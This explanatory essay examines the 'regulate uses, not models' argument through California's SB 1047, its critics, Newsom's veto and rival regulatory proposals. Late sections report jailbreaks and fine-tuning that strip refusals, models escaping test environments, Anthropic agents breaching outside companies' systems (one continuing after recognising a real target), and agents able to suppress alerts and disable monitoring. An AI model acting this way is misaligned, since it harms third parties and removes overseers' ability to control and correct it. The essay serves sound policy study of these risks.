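# "Regulate uses, not models": the argument against frontier AI legislation

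## SB 1047 and the case its opponents made against it

"Regulate uses, not models" is the position that the law should target harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as fraud or hiring discrimination, and place no special duties on the companies that train the underlying models. Its supporters would rely instead on rules for particular applications, enforcement of existing law and better defences. The position became prominent in the United States in 2024, when California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

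### From developer to user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and is usually very expensive to train. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it. If a software firm pays for access to the model and builds it into a product that ranks job applications, the firm is the deployer, the product is an application of the model, and a supermarket manager who uses the product to pick candidates is the user. Training and release are upstream, and everything people do with the model afterwards is downstream.

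A use-based rule imposes duties based on what people use a system for, so if the product wrongly marks down older applicants, the rule would apply to the supermarket or the software firm. A model-based rule instead imposes duties based on properties of the model itself, such as the amount of computation used to train it, so it binds the developer before anyone has used the model to rank applications.

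The use-based approach suits hiring well, because the harm occurs in a familiar setting and an identifiable business is responsible. SB 1047 dealt with a different kind of harm, such as an attack on a power grid that a model used in hiring might also help someone carry out. A rule on permitted uses is unlikely to deter the attacker.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and used computing power costing more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10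 million, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could only be adjusted for inflation. In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed mainly at future models.

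The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled".

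Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm, including risks from later changes to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The public would see a redacted version, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

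A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances. To decide whether a developer had met that standard, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

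These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies without their original safeguards and copies combined with other software. This part of the bill came closest to making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under it to customers.

For oversight, the bill relied on several channels:

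- An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer of the company had to sign an annual statement of compliance.
- Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), to the attorney general.
- Employees and contractors could take concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation. This protection held even if the employer had broken no law, provided that the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
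- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil suits. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model just above the $100 million line, those penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could have imposed them only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

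### The August amendments and the votes

That last condition was part of a package of amendments that Wiener accepted in August 2024, after months of criticism from companies and researchers. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes them item by item. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is a supporter's account, but the main changes he describes appear in the final text.

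| Matter | Before August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Available without any harm | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
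| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Fine-tuning by other firms | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold and $10 million in cost |
| Prices for access | Uniform public price list | No requirement |

The change to penalties mattered most. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the AI company Anthropic had asked for the change, which considerably weakened the bill's protection. It also brought the bill closer to what its opponents wanted. Developers still had duties before any harm occurred, but a developer that neglected them would face no fine until someone had been harmed or was about to be.

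The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown over the summer even though the amendments had softened the bill. Press reports gave differing vote counts, so these figures come from the copy of the official action log on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

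### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. Anthropic did not quite endorse the bill, but after the amendments its chief executive told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* counts at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI who signed a letter of support in September, several of them in disagreement with their own employers.

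The bill's opponents were a broad group with different objections. Some objected in principle to rules on the technology. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compared AI models to electric motors, which can serve good or bad purposes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held that lawmakers should regulate applications and that liability for other people's products would stop developers from sharing their technology. The California Chamber of Commerce, in its *Floor Alert* (2024), complained on behalf of a business coalition that the bill meant "regulating the technology itself". The Chamber had told the Assembly committee in June that liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm, because a developer could not foresee every use of its model, let alone block it.

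Others worried mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, believed the shutdown requirement would end the release of such models, because developers lose control of them once they are released. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, and Google both opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of young companies.

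OpenAI mainly wanted the federal government to act instead. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single specific provision. CalChamber (2024) had taken a similar position to OpenAI's in April, agreeing that safe development was important but considering it a federal matter. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

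The trade association Chamber of Progress made two further objections that are somewhat at odds. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its policy director Todd O'Boyle dismissed the bill as a response to "science fiction fantasies". The association's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that the heaviest duties would fall on startups, giving the largest companies an advantage.

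Only some of these objections support the conclusion that the law should regulate uses. Someone who prefers federal rules may be content with federal rules on developers, and someone who doubts the risk doesn't need use-based rules against it either. In the Chamber of Commerce's alert, for example, the coalition objected to regulating the technology as such, but it also criticised the bill for defining covered models by computing power and cost "rather than capability". That second complaint is about which models the law should cover, and a lawmaker could answer it with a better model-based rule. The coalition also praised the White House's voluntary commitments and the federal government's draft guidance, both of which address model developers.

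### Common misdescriptions

Part of the opposition rested on claims that do not match the bill's text, most often that developers would have to guarantee the safety of their models. The Chamber of Commerce made this claim in late August, when it wrote of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses" by third parties. By then the standard was reasonable care, which a company can meet even if something goes wrong. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", had not required a guarantee either. Brookings pointed out that the bill at that stage expressly said the term did not mean full or practical certainty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which backed the bill, used similarly loose language when it described the original developer as responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had fine-tuned below the threshold.

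The Chamber compared the bill to a law that held an engine's designer automatically liable if someone later built a dangerous car around it. The comparison leaves out two conditions in the final text: the developer must have failed to take reasonable care, and its model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. Even with these conditions, a real disagreement remains. A developer did have to consider what other people might do to its model after release, and the Chamber asked whether release could ever be reasonable if some possibility of catastrophe remained. It could under the final text, which prohibited only unreasonable risk. But it is hard to know how much risk a jury would have found unreasonable, because no court had ruled on such a case.

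Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a reference to the perjury clause in earlier versions of the bill. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken forecast about a model would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the clause.

Li's concern about shutdown had a better basis. A June amendment limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but didn't apply that limit to "a covered model", so a careful reader could conclude that the duty included models already released to the public. The final version closed the gap. The general duty of care could still have made open release riskier for developers. Brookings noted that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might well ask whether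 it was reasonable to release a dangerous model whose safeguards could be removed so easily.

The claim that the bill's duties applied to startups and academics was wrong. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning however little it cost, although the threshold was $10 million. The California Chamber of Commerce argued, more defensibly, that small firms would suffer indirectly if large developers stopped offering their best models. This is a prediction about the market and cannot be checked against the bill's text. The Chamber also warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, but did not mention that a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties or around $500 million in damage.

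Brookings, by contrast, understated the bill's reach when it reported that, after the amendments, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Under the California Legislature's final wording, a limit of that kind applied to civil penalties but not to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The threshold for penalties was also much lower than a critical harm, since an injury to one person could be enough. An injunction would still have required a threat of irreparable injury under ordinary California law, so the attorney general could have acted early only in narrow circumstances.

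### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and accepted a responsibility to regulate them. He saw the central question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model or on a system's actual risks.

His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This objection does not support leaving models unregulated, because one natural response to dangerous small models is to extend the duties to more developers.

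Opponents of model-based rules have most reason to cite the second objection. Newsom wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This is accurate in that a covered model remained covered when its customers used it to write emails, but the bill set no standards for emails. Its duties concerned the model's capacity to contribute to a catastrophe, which does not depend on what most customers do with it. Newsom's criteria fit a model that screens patients or loan applicants, but they are less helpful against a person who wants help with a biological weapon, because that person will probably not be working in a setting that a regulator has labelled high-risk.

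Newsom then disagreed with many of the bill's critics. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in matters of national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it must be based on empirical evidence. As examples he gave the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

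The message therefore only partly supports the use-based position. Newsom adopted its emphasis on the setting in which a system operates, but he did not object to duties on developers as such, and the safety protocols he called for were the core of the bill he rejected. His next step was consistent with this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he convened a working group to design a policy framework for frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, another bill on frontier developers.

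## Different proposals behind "regulate uses, not models"

"Regulate uses, not models" covers several policies, which is why Newsom could adopt one part of the use-based position and reject the rest. Its supporters broadly agree that the law should not regulate model training. Some want no new law at all, while others want detailed rules for hospitals, banks and employers.

### What counts as a use

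A model is a set of trained parameters and the calculation that turns an input into an output. It affects nobody until a computer runs it, usually with other software in an application such as the hiring product described earlier. Deployment means putting a model or an application into operation, for the public or only inside a company. A use is what a person or organisation then does with it, such as drafting a letter or deceiving a pensioner. The model's developer may play no part in these later steps.

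Advocates do not always distinguish between these terms. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, defined "development" as training a model and "usage" as making it part of a working system, especially a high-risk one. His "usage" is closer to deployment. Matt Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote mainly about conduct, such as committing fraud or sharing intimate images without consent. The difference matters legally because a rule on deployment can bind a hospital before it switches a tool on, while a rule on conduct punishes people after they have done something wrong.

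It is also hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Developers change the parameters of released models almost weekly, as Dean Ball pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and one product may combine several models. A law about models therefore has to specify which changes create a new model, as SB 1047 did with its thresholds for fine-tuning.

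### Early statements of the slogan

IBM called for "precision regulation" of AI in January 2020. *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) sets out five duties for companies that provide or own AI systems. Companies would appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, assess the risk of each system, disclose its purpose, explain its important decisions and test it for bias. The strictness of these duties would depend on the system's intended use, its degree of automation and how far people relied on the result. IBM was contrasting targeted rules with broad regulation of technology, and had not yet argued specifically against regulating models.

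The contrast between regulating uses and regulating models came with the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the Council of the EU, representing the member states' governments, proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI, including those who gave their models away. Alex Engler responded in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), under the heading "Regulate risky and harmful applications, not open-source AI models". He wanted open-source models to stay exempt until somebody used them for a purpose the Act covered, such as hiring. His claim was narrower than the later slogan because he accepted that the Council had reasons to consider rules for general-purpose models.

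Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made the argument to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked Congress to govern AI in specific uses and called it "a serious error" to regulate the technology apart from its application. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and observed that the rules for those products depend mainly on their use. She also wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data, so even this well-known statement of the use-based position included a duty on developers.

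Howard's essay followed in July 2023, in answer to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for their developers. Under the heading "Regulate usage, not development", he cited Engler and argued that a model is only a mathematical function, so it cannot do harm until somebody uses it. He mainly feared that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the most powerful models. The slogan had nearly its present wording by November, when the Center for Data Innovation's *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation* (2023) recommended regulating "specific high-risk AI applications, not the underlying AI models".

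All of these authors favoured some regulation of risky applications. Proposals that relied mainly on better enforcement of existing law became prominent later, during the campaigns against bills such as SB 1047.

### Four proposals

Perault, who works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives the clearest statement of the proposal to enforce existing law after harm occurs. He argues that laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade already apply whether or not the offender used AI. He says governments should train prosecutors to build cases involving AI and help agencies share information. He would allow new laws where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits outweigh the costs. In a later a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argued for concentrating on harmful uses until people better understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds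 beyond that of existing tools.

IBM, Engler and Howard support a second proposal, which is to write new rules that apply in advance to risky applications. Montgomery asked for impact assessments and bias tests in areas such as credit and policing, and for the organisations that deploy the systems to monitor and retest them. Howard would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and, in some cases, to pass safety checks first.

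A third approach makes the user liable and shields the developer. *Regulating Machine Learning Open Source Software* gives the example of an image generator. A person who used it to make sexual images of someone without consent would be liable, while its developer could release it without a licence or an audit. In a related argument from April 2024, quoted by Willison (2024), Howard said that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make them.

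Ball proposed shielding developers from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over their customers' misuse. To qualify, developers would choose to accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies, which would certify that the developers met a heightened standard of care. Ball does not support the slogan, since he considers rules on use insufficient by themselves, and his proposal places duties on developers in exchange for the shield.

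A liability shield goes further than Perault's proposal to enforce existing law. Howard acknowledges that toolmakers can be liable under ordinary law if they were negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. An unconditional shield would remove that possibility.

The fourth proposal is to invest in defences. The a16z paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that the government buy defensive AI systems, let AI companies share information about misuse without breaking competition law, and relax model validation rules that, in the firm's view, keep banks from using AI against cyberattacks. Howard proposes securing places where AI could help someone do physical harm, such as chemical laboratories. He concedes that protecting every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

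Advocates often combine these proposals. The a16z roadmap relies mainly on existing law, adds advance rules to protect children and calls for better defences. It also accepts a national rule requiring developers of base models to disclose basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. Despite its slogan, the firm would therefore allow some regulation of models, although this duty is much lighter than those in SB 1047.

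### Rules triggered by models and by companies

SB 1047 was model-based rather than use-based, because it covered models according to how much computation their training used and how much it cost. A model-based rule could also depend on the capabilities a model shows in tests. An entity-based rule depends on the company developing the model, such as its revenue or research spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording for a rule that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They prefer this trigger partly because leading companies change more slowly than leading models. The law could address how a covered company vets staff and guards trade secrets, as well as how it tests its models. According to Lawfare,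 the executive branch was considering a related idea in mid-2026, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

The trigger determines when a law applies, not what it requires or from whom. A law could cover companies based on their spending and require tests of each model. A law triggered by the use of AI in hiring could require documents from the company that trained the model. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, was use-based but would have placed duties on developers and distributors. Opponents of rules on developers therefore cannot assume that a use-based law will exempt developers.

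### Why rules on use can be the heavier burden

Ball disputes the claim, often made by the slogan's supporters, that regulating uses is the lighter option. He distinguishes laws enforced after harm from laws that require companies to act beforehand, and observes that many use-based regimes, including Colorado's AI law and the EU AI Act, are of the second kind. They add procedures to companies' existing legal obligations and can burden firms throughout the economy. Ball was at several policy institutes when he wrote this. He now works for OpenAI, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* notes, so he now has an interest in how the law treats developers.

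The Texas bill is the main example in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. It required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include minor steps towards a final choice. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The employer might also have needed one if it used a language model to help write the job description.

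Ball and Ramakrishnan's example features a small business, although they say the bill exempted small businesses as users. Their point still holds for a larger employer, but it depends on a broad reading of the text, and they acknowledge that judges might have rejected such results as absurd. A narrower definition of "decision" would also have removed many of the cases they worry about. They do not measure the cost of compliance, but a rule on hiring could apply to almost any sizeable employer, whereas they count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

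Perault's proposal avoids most of this burden because it adds no duties before harm occurs, but it has other drawbacks. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the developer would have little or no obligation to prevent the next one. He accepts that enforcement after the fact should remain the main way of policing such crimes, but he considers it unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole burden.

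### Five cases

The four proposals cover different harms. The table shows what each could do about five of them, and the reasons follow.

| Case | User | Existing law | Advance rules on applications | User liability | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot | The fraudster | Yes, if caught | Hardly | Yes, if able to pay | Yes |
| A hospital deploys a triage tool | The nurse | After an injury | Yes | Yes, perhaps unfairly | A little |
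| A stranger fine-tunes open weights | The stranger or a later user | Yes, if identified | Only in a covered application | Yes, if identified | Yes |
| A thief steals a model's weights | The thief or a buyer | Yes, if within reach | No | Yes, if within reach | In part |
| An agent harms an outsider in a company's test | The developer | In part | Only if testing is covered | Yes, against the developer | In part |

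Fraud is the easiest case for Perault because it is a crime whatever tool the offender uses. An advance rule assumes the user will carry out an assessment, which a criminal has no reason to do. User liability gives the victim a claim against the fraudster, who may have disappeared with the money. Banks can block some of the payments, and the a16z proposal to make it easier for them to use AI to defend themselves could help.

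The triage tool ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need treatment. If it regularly underrates one kind of heart attack, patients may die before anyone notices the pattern. The hospital is the deployer and the nurse is the user, while the patient is neither. Advance rules work best in this setting because the hospital is easy to identify and can test the tool against past cases before switching it on. Negligence law also gives the hospital a reason to take care, but people can bring a claim only after an injury.

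If the fault arose in training, a rule that made the nurse or the hospital solely liable could punish someone who had no practical way to find it. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about models that deceive their users, and it also applies to less dramatic defects. If the developer's liability shield covered only deliberate misuse, the hospital could still sue the developer over a defective model.

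A third party who fine-tunes an open-weight model becomes the developer of the modified version and may also be its user. If someone uses that version to make illegal images, existing law and user liability both apply to that person, if the police can identify them. An advance rule would apply only if someone put the model into a regulated application. Engler thought open-source developers could not monitor and prevent misuse after release, and Ball agrees that monitoring is often infeasible for them.

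This counts against a duty to police released copies, but it does not rule out requiring precautions before release, while the original developer can still act. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. None of the four proposals includes such a duty on developers.

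Rules on applications leave a different gap when a model's weights are stolen. They do not require the developer to protect its servers, because they apply only once someone uses the model. Stealing weights is illegal, but a thief who works for a foreign government may never face a court. Defences can help the thief's later targets, but only the developer can secure the weights. Ball's shield covers misuse by customers, so it might still allow a claim that the developer had guarded its weights carelessly, whereas a broader shield would not.

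Howard argues against licensing on the grounds that powerful models would become more tempting to steal if few people could obtain them legally, and that digital copies are easy to pass on. This may be a good reason to doubt that controls on access will last, but it also makes the developer's security more important while they last. SB 1047 would have required developers to have that security in place before training began. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a spy might steal a secret training method rather than a model. A rule about a company's security could cover that loss, but a rule about the properties of its models probably would not.

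The last case concerns an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Suppose a developer tests one before release and it breaks into another company's network. This is no longer hypothetical. The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which models escaped their developers' test environments. No customer or outside deployer is involved, so the agent's only user, if it has one, is the developer.

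Howard claims that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does harm only when someone uses it. He could count running a test as a use, which would fit his premise. But then a law on uses would also govern some of what developers do before release, and the distinction between use and development would no longer protect them from regulation.

Existing law may give the injured company a negligence claim, although a criminal case would be harder if nobody intended the break-in. User liability would also fall on the developer, so shielding developers would make little sense here. Advance rules would help only if legislators listed internal testing among the risky applications. Defences would depend on how well the company, which had no warning of the test, had protected its network.

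### Models sold as online services

The distinction between developer and user is also less clear when the developer runs the model as an online service. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and every request passes through them, so the developer can look for signs of misuse, refuse a request or close an account. The maker of Montgomery's wrench cannot do any of this, because it doesn't know how the wrench is used after it leaves the factory.

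A duty to monitor for illicit requests could therefore count as a rule on use or as a rule on developers. It concerns what customers do, but Ball includes this monitoring among the tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. In his hypothetical case of 10,000 frauds, the developer might notice one account sending thousands of similar requests, while each police force would see only a few victims.

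IBM's 2020 proposal leads to a similar result. It assigned responsibility according to which organisation had better control over preventing harm, and it recognised that a company could be both provider and owner of a system. Under this principle, a developer that hosts its own chatbot bears much of the responsibility. The a16z roadmap does something similar for children. It would require providers, including developers that offer their own chatbots to the public, to offer parental controls and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

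Responsibility is more divided when another firm builds a product on the service. That firm knows what the product is for and who its customers are, while the developer sees the requests but may not know their purpose. A piece of code might come from a security team testing its own network or from a criminal attacking someone else's. A sensible rule might require something from both companies. The line between developer and user is much clearer for open-weight models, because the developer loses control over a copy once someone downloads it. But the people who misuse those copies may be the hardest for the police to trace.

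## The argument that AI is a general-purpose tool

Ng uses the electric motor and Montgomery the wrench to argue that a tool has many purposes and its maker should not have to answer for what other people do with it. Most versions of "regulate uses, not models" rely on this comparison, so their strength depends largely on how closely AI models resemble motors and wrenches.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) distinguished technologies, which are tools with many possible uses, from applications, which meet particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, electric vehicle, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small for most purposes, which would prevent guided bombs but also deprive the public of blenders and dialysis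 machines. In a TIME article that August, he added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank.

Perault's example is a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but it has no separate regime for how companies make hammers. He also points to the internet's technical protocols: TCP/IP, which computers use to exchange data, and HTTP and SMTP, which underlie websites and email. Congress put no obligations on these protocols when it promoted computer networking in 1992. Developers could build on them freely, and the law held developers or their users accountable if they broke it.

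In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose tool does harm only when somebody applies it to a particular purpose.
2. The tool's developer can neither foresee nor control all the purposes to which people will apply it.
3. A duty to prevent what one cannot foresee or control is unfair, and it is also useless, because nobody can fulfil it.
4. The law should therefore place its duties on applications and not on the tool.

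For the conclusion to hold, someone downstream must also be able to foresee and control the harm better than the developer can, a condition Ng and Perault leave unstated. Otherwise the law would only move the duty from one party that cannot fulfil it to another. A blender manufacturer can meet this condition because it knows what its product is for and can test it. A small firm that builds on a frontier model may know its customers well but little about the model.

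### Whether safety is a property of models

Ng supported his case with *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their argument is better than the comparison with motors because it explains what information a model would need to prevent misuse and why it usually lacks that information.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails at all.

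The same problem arises in biology, where most of the questions a would-be attacker might ask are about ordinary laboratory work, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. None of these people has to bypass the model's safeguards, so stronger safeguards would not stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model, for example in email scanners.

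They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and a model should refuse to produce them. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect its argument to apply less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by a method its trainers did not intend.

They would still give developers some responsibility for misuse. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also think developers, who profit from beneficial uses, ought morally to bear some of the costs of harmful ones, and they regret that the law has no tool to enforce this. Ng cited the essay against a bill that placed duties on developers, but it supports only part of his position. It gives good reasons to doubt that a developer can certify a model as safe against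 misuse, but it doesn't settle what else the law might require of developers.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thought the essay's title claimed too much. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, he argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

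Later developments have also weakened parts of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automating the search for vulnerabilities, but their finding was about the models of early 2024. The point about missing context holds up better, but it assumes that a person uses the model for one step and does the rest. An agent that chooses a target, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the data has much of the context that a chatbot lacks. A criminal could still divide the work among several accounts so that no single request looked suspicious, although this would take more skill and effort.

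### What developers can control

SB 1047 did not require developers to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, which Ng rightly says is impossible. Developers can still reduce misuse, and how much depends on the methods they use.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Ng pointed out in 2024 that people regularly found "jailbreaks", prompts that get around this training, and that Anthropic researchers had published one that worked on leading models. In more recent tests, three Anthropic models entered outside companies' systems even though, Anthropic reported, they had their usual safety training. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised this too but continued. Training evidently affects behaviour, but not dependably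 enough for developers to rely on it alone.

Developers that run their models as online services can add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that appear dangerous. Anthropic ran its tests without them. It said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but these tests could not confirm that. If the company is right, it had an effective control and left it off to measure what the models could do. But a classifier that sees only the text of a phishing email faces the same difficulty as the model that wrote it.

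Monitoring is more promising because it lets a developer examine an account's whole history instead of a single request. Human analysts can take their time, and an attack may reveal what the earlier requests were for. Narayanan and Kapoor considered monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model, but in 2024 they lacked good evidence of how well it worked because developers published so little about it.

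The 2026 incidents provide some evidence, although it concerns the companies' own agents, not their customers. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within about a day of starting. The earliest had occurred in April, three months before Anthropic looked. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running its tests. The State of California also alleges that OpenAI discovered agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

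Developers can also widen access to a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published larger and larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months while it watched for misuse. A company can open a new model to a few trusted customers first, or keep it for its own staff. This limits how many outsiders can misuse the model and gives other people time to prepare. It does not address risks inside the company, where the newest models are used first.

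Most of these controls, including monitoring, disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect copies running elsewhere. The published model is still trained to refuse some requests, but Ng wrote in 2024 that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes these refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its customers, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor would extend the duty to hosts.

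Ng takes this lack of control as a reason not to hold open-weight developers responsible. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead asks why developers who cannot vouch for their products should be exempt from safety requirements. Both accept that developers lose control of an open-weight model after release, but before release they can choose what goes into the training data and test how easily others can undo the safeguards. A separate objection is that duties at that stage would burden open-weight developers too heavily.

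The differences in control also limit Perault's comparison with internet protocols. A protocol is a published standard, and nobody operates SMTP or keeps a record of everyone who uses it. An open-weight model resembles a protocol in this respect. A model that a company runs on its own computers for paying customers is closer to an email service, whose operator can filter spam and suspend accounts.

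### Goods that the law controls at source

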